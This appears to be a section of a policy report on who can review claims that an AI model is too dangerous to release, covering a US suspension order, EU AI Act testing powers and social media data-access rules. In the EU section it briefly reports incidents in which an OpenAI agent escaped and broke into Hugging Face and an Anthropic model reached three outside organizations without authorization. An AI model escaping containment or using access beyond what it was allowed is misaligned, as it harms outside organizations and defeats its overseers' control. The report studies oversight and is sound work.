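The government had good reasons to act quickly in June, even on thin evidence. Suppose each day that a model is offline does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a badly compromised model online until its developer repairs it would do 200 (both figures are invented). If officials see a 10% chance that the problem is that serious, the expected harm of leaving the model online is 20, which justifies a suspension of up to 20 days. If tests then lower the estimated chance to 1%, the expected harm falls to 2, which justifies only two more days. A suspension that was right when it began can therefore become unjustified within a week if officials learn that a serious problem is unlikely.

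The NSA could make its threshold public and still keep the test tasks secret. There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, since a developer that knew them exactly could train its model to do badly on them, and a list of them might show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. The NSA could announce, for example, that the threshold covers any model able to take over a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the design of its test network classified. Developers and critics would then know what was in dispute.

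Security only partly explains the government's position, because officials also had other interests in the outcome. The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. If so, the official who judges whether a model is dangerously good at hacking runs an agency that benefits from that ability. Trump had also suggested that the government could own stakes in leading AI companies. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical objections to some military uses of AI, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court.

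Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, and that quarrel may explain the difference. A more ordinary explanation is that Fable 5 was already in public use when officials learned of the bypass, while OpenAI had been discussing its model with them before release. Both explanations fit the public record. A detailed statement of reasons in June would have made it easier to choose between them.

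### What an adjudicator needs besides being outside the company

The June order shows how much published criteria would have helped. Afterward, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. The table applies Anthropic's four proposed criteria to the Amazon technique. The scores are a rough reading of the public evidence and do not come from Anthropic.

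| Criterion | Likely score for the Amazon technique |
|---|---|
| How far it takes the user beyond existing tools | Low, since weaker public models did the same work |
| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Low, if Anthropic is right that the technique was narrow |
| How easily someone could turn it into an attack | Uncertain, since the prompt was simple but the results were minor |
| How easily others could discover it | Possibly high, since it resembled an ordinary request to fix code |

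Officials could have disagreed with any of these scores, perhaps arguing that an easily discovered technique deserves a quick response even when its first results are harmless. But with a published scale, Anthropic and independent experts would have known which judgment to challenge, and officials would have had to treat the next company's jailbreak the same way. A scale written only by developers would have its own bias, so a public body should have the final say over its wording.

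An adjudicator also has to be independent of the agencies that use the models or negotiate with their makers. Liu proposes that government-sponsored research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would help with errors and pressure from companies, but it would do less about pressure from the government, because the centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would need the right to publish at least their conclusions without White House approval.

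A government can explain such a decision without exposing secrets. Lutnick could have given Anthropic a written description of the reported bypass, put any classified evidence in a separate annex, and published a short explanation of why the danger justified cutting off hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would benefit a company in Anthropic's position and anyone who wants to know whether the company or the government was right.

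The executive order limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered. A deadline for each decision would stop a temporary restriction from continuing only because nobody had reviewed it. In an emergency, officials could act first and produce their evidence within a week. The restriction would end after that week unless they renewed it with new reasons.

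An independent adjudicator with clear criteria could still leave researchers out if it only decided whether a model is too dangerous for the public. The executive order describes trusted partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and it has no comparable provision for people who want to test a finding that a model is dangerous. Liu wants the government to publish criteria for choosing these partners based on their function. Checking disputed findings should be one of those functions.

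An adjudicator that restricts a model should therefore be required to consider which evaluators can safely keep using it and on what terms. The limited return of Mythos 5 showed that Anthropic could serve a short list of approved organizations while everyone else waited. If that list had included the UK institute from the first day, its testers could have repeated Amazon's experiment while the government decided how long to keep Fable 5 offline.

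## The European Union: a regulator that can review the finding

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to make an advanced AI model available for testing. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the Commission exercises it through its AI Office. The EU's rules on what the Commission may demand are public, while the American threshold for dangerous cyber capability is classified.

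Those rules test a developer's claim that a model is safe enough to sell much more thoroughly than a claim that a model is too dangerous to share.

### How the law classifies a model

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time. Under Article 51, which activeMind.legal reproduces, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

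A common rule of thumb puts the computation used in training at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the line. The same model trained on half the data would need 6 × 10²⁴ and fall below it. Neither figure shows whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

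The classification is therefore different from a threshold finding. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations has to look for dangerous abilities but might not find any.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. It can also designate a model on its own initiative. The developer must then wait six months and give new reasons to request a reassessment. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

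Independent experts can prompt the Commission to act. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a body of 60 specialists whose tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 163*, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding article is weaker, since it provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

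Developers have little reason to exaggerate at this stage. A model in the class faces more testing, reporting and outside access, so its developer is more likely to be tempted to argue that it doesn't belong there. If the developer does so, the Commission makes the final decision.

### What developers must define and justify

The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Code is voluntary and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the law. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also hosts the Code's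 safety rules under the title *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Every company that signs this chapter must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the developer must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", which are in effect capability thresholds, and set at least one above what the model can do. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to keep risk acceptable. A framework with no threshold for cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, could not satisfy the Code.

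The developer still writes the tiers. A vague phrase like "significant help" would need a method of measurement, but the developer could choose a method under which its model is unlikely to reach the tier.

The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose a developer sets a tier at a 30% success rate on a simulated network attack, and its model succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts. The measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%, so the developer could not safely conclude that the model is below the tier. With 40 successes in 200 attempts, the top of the interval would fall to about 26%. The margin must also allow for tests that failed to show everything the model can do, a problem that a larger sample does not fix.

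The developer sets out its conclusions in a Model Report, which it must normally give the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples would partly answer the complaint that Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview were a "highlight reel".

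But only the AI Office would get the answer. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Even the AI Office's copy may be redacted if a national security law that applies to the developer requires it. That exception could become important for American companies if their government classifies more of its test results.

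A developer must use the Model Report to justify going ahead with a model, but the Code does not require it to prove that a model is dangerous before withholding it. A developer that considers the risk unacceptable must restrict or withdraw the model, and the Code lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a suitable safety measure. These rules are sensible for preventing accidents, but they are far better at catching developers that understate risk than those that overstate it. For models on sale, the report provides a partial check on exaggeration, because the developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

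### Two exceptions to outside testing before release

A developer that signs the Code must have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before releasing it. The evaluators may not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The developer has to give them adequate computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and a helpful-only version. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far longer than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

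A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. On quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

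The developer decides whether its model meets these conditions and defends the decision in the Model Report. The Code does not require the AI Office to agree beforehand, so the Office might not object until after the model is on sale. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped.

The exception also allows minor gains in ability that add no material risk. It is unclear whether a model released under the exception can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of ten releases, each scoring one point higher than the last, could end with a model ten points above any that outsiders had tested.

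This exception is of little use to a developer that overstates a model's danger, because the developer could hardly announce an unprecedented danger and then tell the AI Office that the same model is no riskier than its predecessor.

The other exception covers a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it fails to appoint one, it may go ahead without one but must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Here too the developer decides first, because it judges the applicants and then explains to the AI Office why it appointed none.

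A finding of danger could make this exception easier to claim. Evaluators need suitable security and expertise in the particular risk, and few groups have both facilities secure enough for an unfiltered model and specialists in biological weapons. A developer could set its requirements so high that no evaluator met them, whether out of caution or to avoid scrutiny. The Code gives rejected applicants no way to appeal.

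### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

The AI Office is working on standards that would limit this discretion. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited specialists to an online workshop on how qualified and independent an evaluator engaged by a developer should be. The office selected 20 organizations, and experts from 19 of them took part on 15 July.

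The European Commission published the event report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on 21 October. It describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants mostly liked the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. This is hard because developers often pay for the tests or supply the computing power. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which it says may change.

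A public score would make it harder for a developer to claim that it had found no suitable evaluator. If three groups had scored well and applied, the AI Office could ask why the developer turned down all three. But a system that rewarded long experience and expensive security would favor evaluators who already work with developers. A small university group with good reasons to doubt a company's finding might score badly. The planned standards cover only evaluators whom developers engage, and separate rules cover the Commission's own experts.

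### Free access after release

The Code's most useful provision for critics applies once a model is on the market. The developer must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and, if available, to its written reasoning. It must also give them the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question, such as a helpful-only model. Only models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt, and the developer is again the first to judge whether a model qualifies.

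Under the Code, a biologist chosen to evaluate Claude Fable 5 would receive the underlying model with its biology filters reduced or removed. Free access would also spare independent groups the cost of long tests.

The developer chooses these evaluators, whereas under the EU's Digital Services Act an outside authority decides which researchers receive social media data. The developer must at least publish its criteria for assessing applications. The Code reasonably allows stricter criteria and security measures for the version with the fewest safeguards, but it doesn't say how many evaluators are "adequate". A developer could admit three friendly groups, reject a fourth, and argue that it had kept its promise.

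Evaluators who get in receive a safe harbor. The developer may not take legal action against them or retaliate by technical means, such as closing their accounts, because of their tests or what they publish. In return, they must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service or misuse confidential user data;
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

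They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, which can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. The developer first decides whether a case is exceptional and does not have to ask the AI Office. The safe harbor does not clearly protect a researcher who tests the public product without having been selected.

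These promises come close to an access floor. Like AEF-1, they fix some terms of access in advance, and a finding that the model is dangerous does not cancel them, though it can narrow who qualifies.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model, so it does not depend on the developer's choice of evaluators. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Anthropic received far less detail with the American order in June.

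The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets the rules for carrying out these evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

Under the regulation, the access "may include but is not limited to" all levels granted to the developer's own employees. The text mentions source code, model weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. The developer must remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs of the testers' activity where necessary, so that it cannot study the test while it is under way.

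This goes much further than the terms that outside evaluators usually negotiate. If a developer secretly weakened its public model, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5, the Commission's testers could detect it by comparing that model with the version employees used. They could also examine the evidence behind a "cannot rule out" finding, though the finding would still be hard to refute.

Developers have substantial safeguards. A company can object to an expert who lacks independence or competence. If the Commission issues preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the company has at least 21 days to respond and can see documents in the file. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or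 other public interests. A developer's own announcement that its model is dangerous would not satisfy both conditions.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed employee-level access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He thought the March draft's rules on experts' independence were weaker than those for experts who advise the EU on medicines and food. The final text fixed one of the gaps he identified by requiring experts to declare their interests. Under that text, the Commission must also consider any contracts an expert had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Uuk wanted to let people with recent industry ties serve until August 2028, because so few others are qualified.

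His objection about secrecy matters more for critics. The draft did not require the Commission to publish the results of its evaluations, even in summary, and the institute's outline of the adopted regulation does not list publication as a subject either. The Commission could therefore find that a company had greatly exaggerated a danger without the public learning of it. The Commission could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, so these rarely justify withholding the conclusion.

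The AI Office also needs enough staff to use its powers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed its rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without enough staff, the office would have to accept most Model Reports largely on trust.

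### Models that stay off the market

The Commission's powers are least certain when a developer withholds a model completely. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. A developer that declared a model too dangerous for anyone outside the company could therefore leave the Commission without a clear right to test it. The Code mentions models that a developer only builds or uses internally, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Commission's legal powers.

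A limited release is harder to classify. Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to dozens of organizations and planned to charge them, so the release went beyond laboratory research. If a developer supplied such a model to a customer in the EU, the Commission would have a good argument that the model was on the market, even though the public could not buy it. The argument would be much weaker if every customer were American.

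The first enforcement dispute under the Act raises a similar question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents. In one, an escaped OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

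Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing the Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. It quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing before release. The wording of the research exclusion supports the companies' view that it does not. But the Code expects developers to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale, and an agent that breaks into another company has caused harm outside the laboratory. If the companies' view prevails, a developer that keeps a model entirely in-house will have a strong defense against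 a demand for access.

On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month. They would concern how the companies contained and tested their agents. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. Neither company is accused of exaggerating a danger to keep critics out, so the cases may show how far the Commission's powers reach without showing how it would respond to such exaggeration.

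### Who can start a review

A researcher whom a developer has shut out cannot force the Commission to review the developer's finding. The Act and the Commission's complaint procedures offer several ways to raise a concern, but none fits this case well.

| Route | Who can use it | Use to an excluded researcher |
|---|---|---|
| General complaint | Anyone | Excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models |
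| Downstream complaint | Those who build AI systems on another company's model | Covers those duties, but most researchers do not qualify |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer or a company using AI | Anonymous, but meant for insiders |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel | The panel decides whether to send one |
| Request from a national authority | Market surveillance authorities | The authority has to take up the case |

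The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from any person or organization, but not about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risk. Complaints about those articles go through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A downstream provider is a company or other body that offers an AI system built on someone else's model, such as a medical assistant that runs on Claude.

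A university laboratory that offered such a system might qualify, though it would have to explain why. A business that depends on the developer may hesitate to complain, because complaints are not anonymous. The Commission promises confidentiality, but Uuk warned that a developer who learned of a complaint could raise prices or cut off service. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. The regulation gives researchers no equivalent right. Uuk wanted them to be able to submit evidence formally, as interested third parties can in EU competition cases.

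Even a researcher with the right to complain might have a weak case. The Code is voluntary, and it requires signatories to admit enough evaluators, but not every qualified applicant. A developer could refuse one critic without necessarily breaking any rule, even if the critic was right about the model.

A researcher's realistic course is to persuade someone who has the power to act. The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative. It can also investigate at the request of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, according to a passage of the preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*. Members of the scientific panel may be more receptive to technical evidence, and an alert can include information that the panel has gathered itself. A researcher could send them a failed replication or proof that cheaper public models have the same ability.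 But Article 90 does not oblige the panel to reply, and even after a formal alert, the Commission can decide not to demand the model.

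## Social media data: researcher access decided by an outside authority

Since October 2025, people in the EU who study large social media platforms have had the right to ask a public authority to make a platform share internal data with them. People who study AI models have no such right. Platforms usually cite privacy or trade secrets when they turn researchers away, and AI developers cite danger, but in both cases the company holds the evidence, argues that sharing it would harm other people, and chooses who may see it. An American dispute from 2021 shows that an outside body can correct a company's stated reason for cutting off researchers, but that this helps little if the body cannot restore their access.

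### The Ad Observatory dispute

In 2020, a team at New York University led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy released Ad Observer, a browser extension for studying political advertising. Volunteers who installed it sent the team the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The explanations revealed which groups an advertiser was targeting, which Facebook's own archive of political ads left out. The team published the results on a website, Ad Observatory, which reporters in several states used to cover that year's election.

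Laura Edelson told a congressional subcommittee that data from 16,000 volunteers showed that more than 100,000 political ads were missing from Facebook's archive (*Testimony of Laura Edelson*, 2021). Facebook also deliberately excluded some categories, such as ads bought by organizations it classed as news publishers. Finding these gaps required a second source to compare with the archive.

Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts on 3 August 2021. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Mike Clark (2021), Facebook's product management director, wrote that the extension evaded the company's detection systems and collected data automatically, against its terms. He said the extension also gathered information about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. Facebook had warned the team before the launch, and in October 2020 it sent a formal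 letter giving them 45 days to stop. It later offered them its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive. The researchers declined, and Edelson objected that the data covered only the three months before the vote.

The evidence about the tool mostly favors the researchers. Edelson said that Facebook was defending the privacy of advertisers, whose names and pages the extension recorded. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice before recommending it, according to its post *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. It found that the extension collected ads and targeting details, but no personal posts or information about friends. Facebook's side had a better argument about what the extension could see. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* argues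 that the extension had access to information about volunteers' friends, who had never agreed to this. A later version could have collected that information, although the code was public and anyone could have noticed the change.

The suspension left the extension running but cut the team off from the research interface to Facebook's ad archive and from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts, because researchers signed in to both with their personal accounts. The team had used these data to find that posts from sources of misinformation drew six times as much engagement as factual news. Facebook had objected to the data collected through the extension, but the suspension blocked access to data that Facebook itself supplied.

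Neither this mismatch nor the timing proves that privacy was a pretext. Closing accounts is an ordinary penalty for breaking a platform's terms. Facebook closed the accounts hours after Edelson told it that she and McCoy were studying disinformation on the platform on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol, according to *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the researchers. But Facebook had by then been demanding for more than nine months that they stop.

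### What the regulator's reply changed

Clark wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had imposed the order after Facebook's earlier privacy violations. Many readers would have concluded that the order required Facebook to act as it did.

Two days later, Samuel Levine (2021), the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that this was inaccurate. The company had by then acknowledged the inaccuracy. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine wrote that the order did not stop Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest", and that he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

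If a privacy lawyer had read the order the same way, Facebook could have answered with its own lawyers. But it could not credibly claim to understand the order better than the agency that issued and enforced it. After Levine's letter, Facebook's only remaining basis for the suspension was its terms of service, which it was free to waive, so it had to defend the suspension as its own decision.

The letter did not reopen the accounts. Levine wrote that resolving individual disputes was not the FTC's role, and Edelson still had no access when she testified on 28 September. In a 2023 episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, *Before Laura Edelson was the DOJ’s chief antitrust technologist*, she recalled that the interruption lasted about nine months. It began about a week before the team planned to launch a version of the site for the German election.

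An AI developer that cites its own safety framework is harder to correct in this way, because no outside body wrote the rule. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview without relying on any rule. If a developer wrongly invoked the US National Security Agency's classified cyber threshold, the agency could contradict it, but critics could not check the agency's answer.

### How Article 40 works

Companies can also withdraw access they once gave freely. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that X, formerly Twitter, ended its free data service for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

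Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, legally requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Researchers who want internal data apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent national authority. They can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most of the large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

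The platform has no say in which researchers qualify. Applicants must belong to a research organization, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research. They must disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) warns that disclosing such interests is not enough. Applicants must also show that they can protect the data and need it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or to assess what the platform is doing about those risks. They must promise to publish their results free of charge.

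The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the details. If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that fixes the dates and conditions of access. One condition might be that the researchers work in a secure environment from which they cannot copy anything. The coordinator also publishes a summary of the request.

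A platform can ask the coordinator to change the request only if it does not have the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. Under Article 40, the coordinator would decide whether the substitute is good enough, whereas in 2021 Facebook itself decided that its election data were a good enough substitute for what the extension collected.

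When a platform objects on security grounds, the coordinator considers whether the platform has given evidence of the weakness, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how much the conditions of access already reduce the risk. It can consult experts who have no ties to either side. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

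A platform that still disagrees can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the mediation fails. The platform can also go to court, but Coimisiún na Meán notes that the rules do not expressly give platforms a right to appeal a request or to refuse access. If the platform refuses anyway, the European Commission can open an investigation. The maximum fine for a breach is 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

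| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for a change | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the change | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Both | 40 working days |

A dispute that used all of this time would last about 33 weeks, even without an extension or a court case. Under these time limits, if Edelson had filed an application for her German project on the day Facebook closed her accounts, she could have waited until late November for a first decision, two months after Germany voted.

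Applicants have fewer protections than platforms. A researcher whose application is rejected receives reasons and can apply again. But the regulation offers mediation only to the platform, and the coordinators' public portal does not list rejected applications. Approved researchers are more secure, because only the coordinator can decide that they no longer meet the conditions and end their access early, and it must let them respond first.

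### The first year of applications

An application filed when the regulation took effect should have received an answer by late February 2026. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that the coordinators had not yet approved any application for internal data. According to the summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), coordinators examine applications very closely and ask several rounds of questions before they consider approval. Researchers need a separate application for each platform, and Ireland is responsible for most of them.

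Careful vetting is reasonable when the data include what individual people have read and watched. But until a researcher is approved, a platform has no reasoned request to contest. Nobody yet knows how strictly the coordinators will judge a platform's claim that access would endanger security or trade secrets.

Researchers and platforms also disagree about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, observes that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Platforms tend to take the word to mean ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated figures. They have to publish catalogs of the data they hold, but Weller called these catalogs superficial. The regulation does not limit requests to data listed in the catalogs, but a researcher may struggle to describe data that no outsider has seen.

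In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. This was its first decision against a company for breaching the Act. Public data, such as openly visible posts, come under a separate part of Article 40, in which researchers apply directly to the platform and no coordinator can make the request for them. The fine shows that the Commission will punish a platform that abuses its control over access, but it came about two years after the investigation opened, which is a long time for a researcher to wait.

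In August 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT under the Act, classing it as a very large search engine because the law has no category for AI services. Researchers can therefore ask for OpenAI's internal data about ChatGPT, perhaps including tests of new features. The designation depends on the size of the public audience, so it would not cover a separate model that OpenAI gave to only twenty customers.

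### An imagined request for a restricted AI model

Suppose the EU extended Article 40 to AI models and gave its AI Office the coordinator's role. A developer has withheld a model because it might help novices make a known biological weapon. A university microbiologist doubts this and wants to test the model without its filters.

She submits proof of her university post, her funding sources and a security plan. She must also explain why she cannot use something already available, which is easy if the public version sends every biology question to a weaker model. It helps that she meets the condition of independence from commercial interests. That condition would exclude Stanislav Fort, whose company competes with Anthropic's cybersecurity program, although his tests of small models were among the most informative checks on Anthropic's claims.

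The AI Office approves the researcher's request and sets the conditions. She will work on the developer's premises and computers, and take away only her scores and notes that a security officer has checked. Under the existing regulation, the operator of a secure environment must provide enough computing power for the research, which would matter a great deal to a university group running long tests. The operator must also keep logs of who uses the environment, and a developer that ran the environment itself could study them.

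The developer objects. It cannot deny having the model, though it might never have built a version without filters. It could argue that the researcher might steal the weights or learn trade secrets, but the secure room largely addresses both risks. Its main worry is that she, or someone who reads her notes, might learn how to make a weapon. Article 40's two grounds do not cover that risk, because they protect the company's service and its confidential information. A law written for AI would have to add danger to the public as a third ground. It would also have to list access to models, or developers could argue that a model is not "data".

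If that ground were added, the three tests for a security objection would suit the case well. To show that the danger was substantiated, the developer would have to give the AI Office its evidence for the threshold finding. A developer that had overstated the danger would then have to either submit weak evidence or give the microbiologist access.

Under the second test, on the likelihood and severity of harm, the developer would have to compare the researcher with those it had already admitted. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 50 organizations. If a research group was as likely as each of them to leak something dangerous, adding one would have raised the total risk by less than 2%. A developer could reasonably reply that a large bank has better security than a university laboratory, but it would have to make that argument to the AI Office, which would decide.

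The developer would also have to suggest an alternative. It might offer transcripts of its own trial, in which novices planned laboratory work with and without the model. The microbiologist could use these to check the scoring, but not to find out whether a different test would have produced another result. The AI Office would have to decide whether the transcripts were enough for her purpose.

### Why a dangerous ability is harder to share than personal data

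Researchers can often remove the sensitive part of personal data and still answer their question. Edelson's team needed to know that an advertiser had targeted married men, but not which married men had seen the ad. She compared this to research on lung cancer, which does not require anyone to publish the names of smokers. When researchers need individual records, a secure room can prevent anyone from taking them out.

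Deleting names can make social media data safer to share, but the microbiologist can't remove the dangerous part of what she studies. To find out whether the model gives usable instructions for a weapon, she has to evaluate the instructions themselves. A secure room can keep the text from leaving, but it can't stop her from remembering it. A leak could also do much more harm. Leaked personal data can seriously harm the people in the data set, but a leaked method for making a weapon could kill people who had no connection to the research. An authority should therefore require a much lower chance of a leak before it approves such a test.

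Testers can reduce the danger by using a harmless organism that requires similar techniques, or by dividing the work so that nobody sees a complete method. Both precautions give the developer grounds to dispute the result. If the model does badly with the harmless organism, the developer can say it would have done better with the dangerous one. The AI Office could limit this argument by having both sides agree before testing on what the substitute task would show.

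Cybersecurity is closer to the case of personal data. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where a successful attack harmed nobody. If a tester finds a flaw in real software, its maintainers can fix it, which makes knowledge of the flaw much less dangerous. An authority could therefore approve cyber tests more readily than biological ones, even when a developer describes both dangers as equally alarming.

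The microbiologist could still publish results by reporting how often the model succeeded without printing its answers. Social media researchers face a similar restriction, since they are not allowed to show the platform's data even to the reviewers of their papers.

Article 40's deadlines would be far too slow for AI. Under them, someone who applied to test Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, 7 April 2026, could have waited until about the end of July for a first decision, well after Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5. If the company had used every stage of objection and mediation, the dispute would have ended around the start of December, after two further versions. Under the Act, a researcher's vetted status covers only one project. An authority for AI could instead vet both people and secure rooms in advance, leaving only the terms of the test to settle when a new model arrived.

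## AEF-1: a minimum of access agreed in advance

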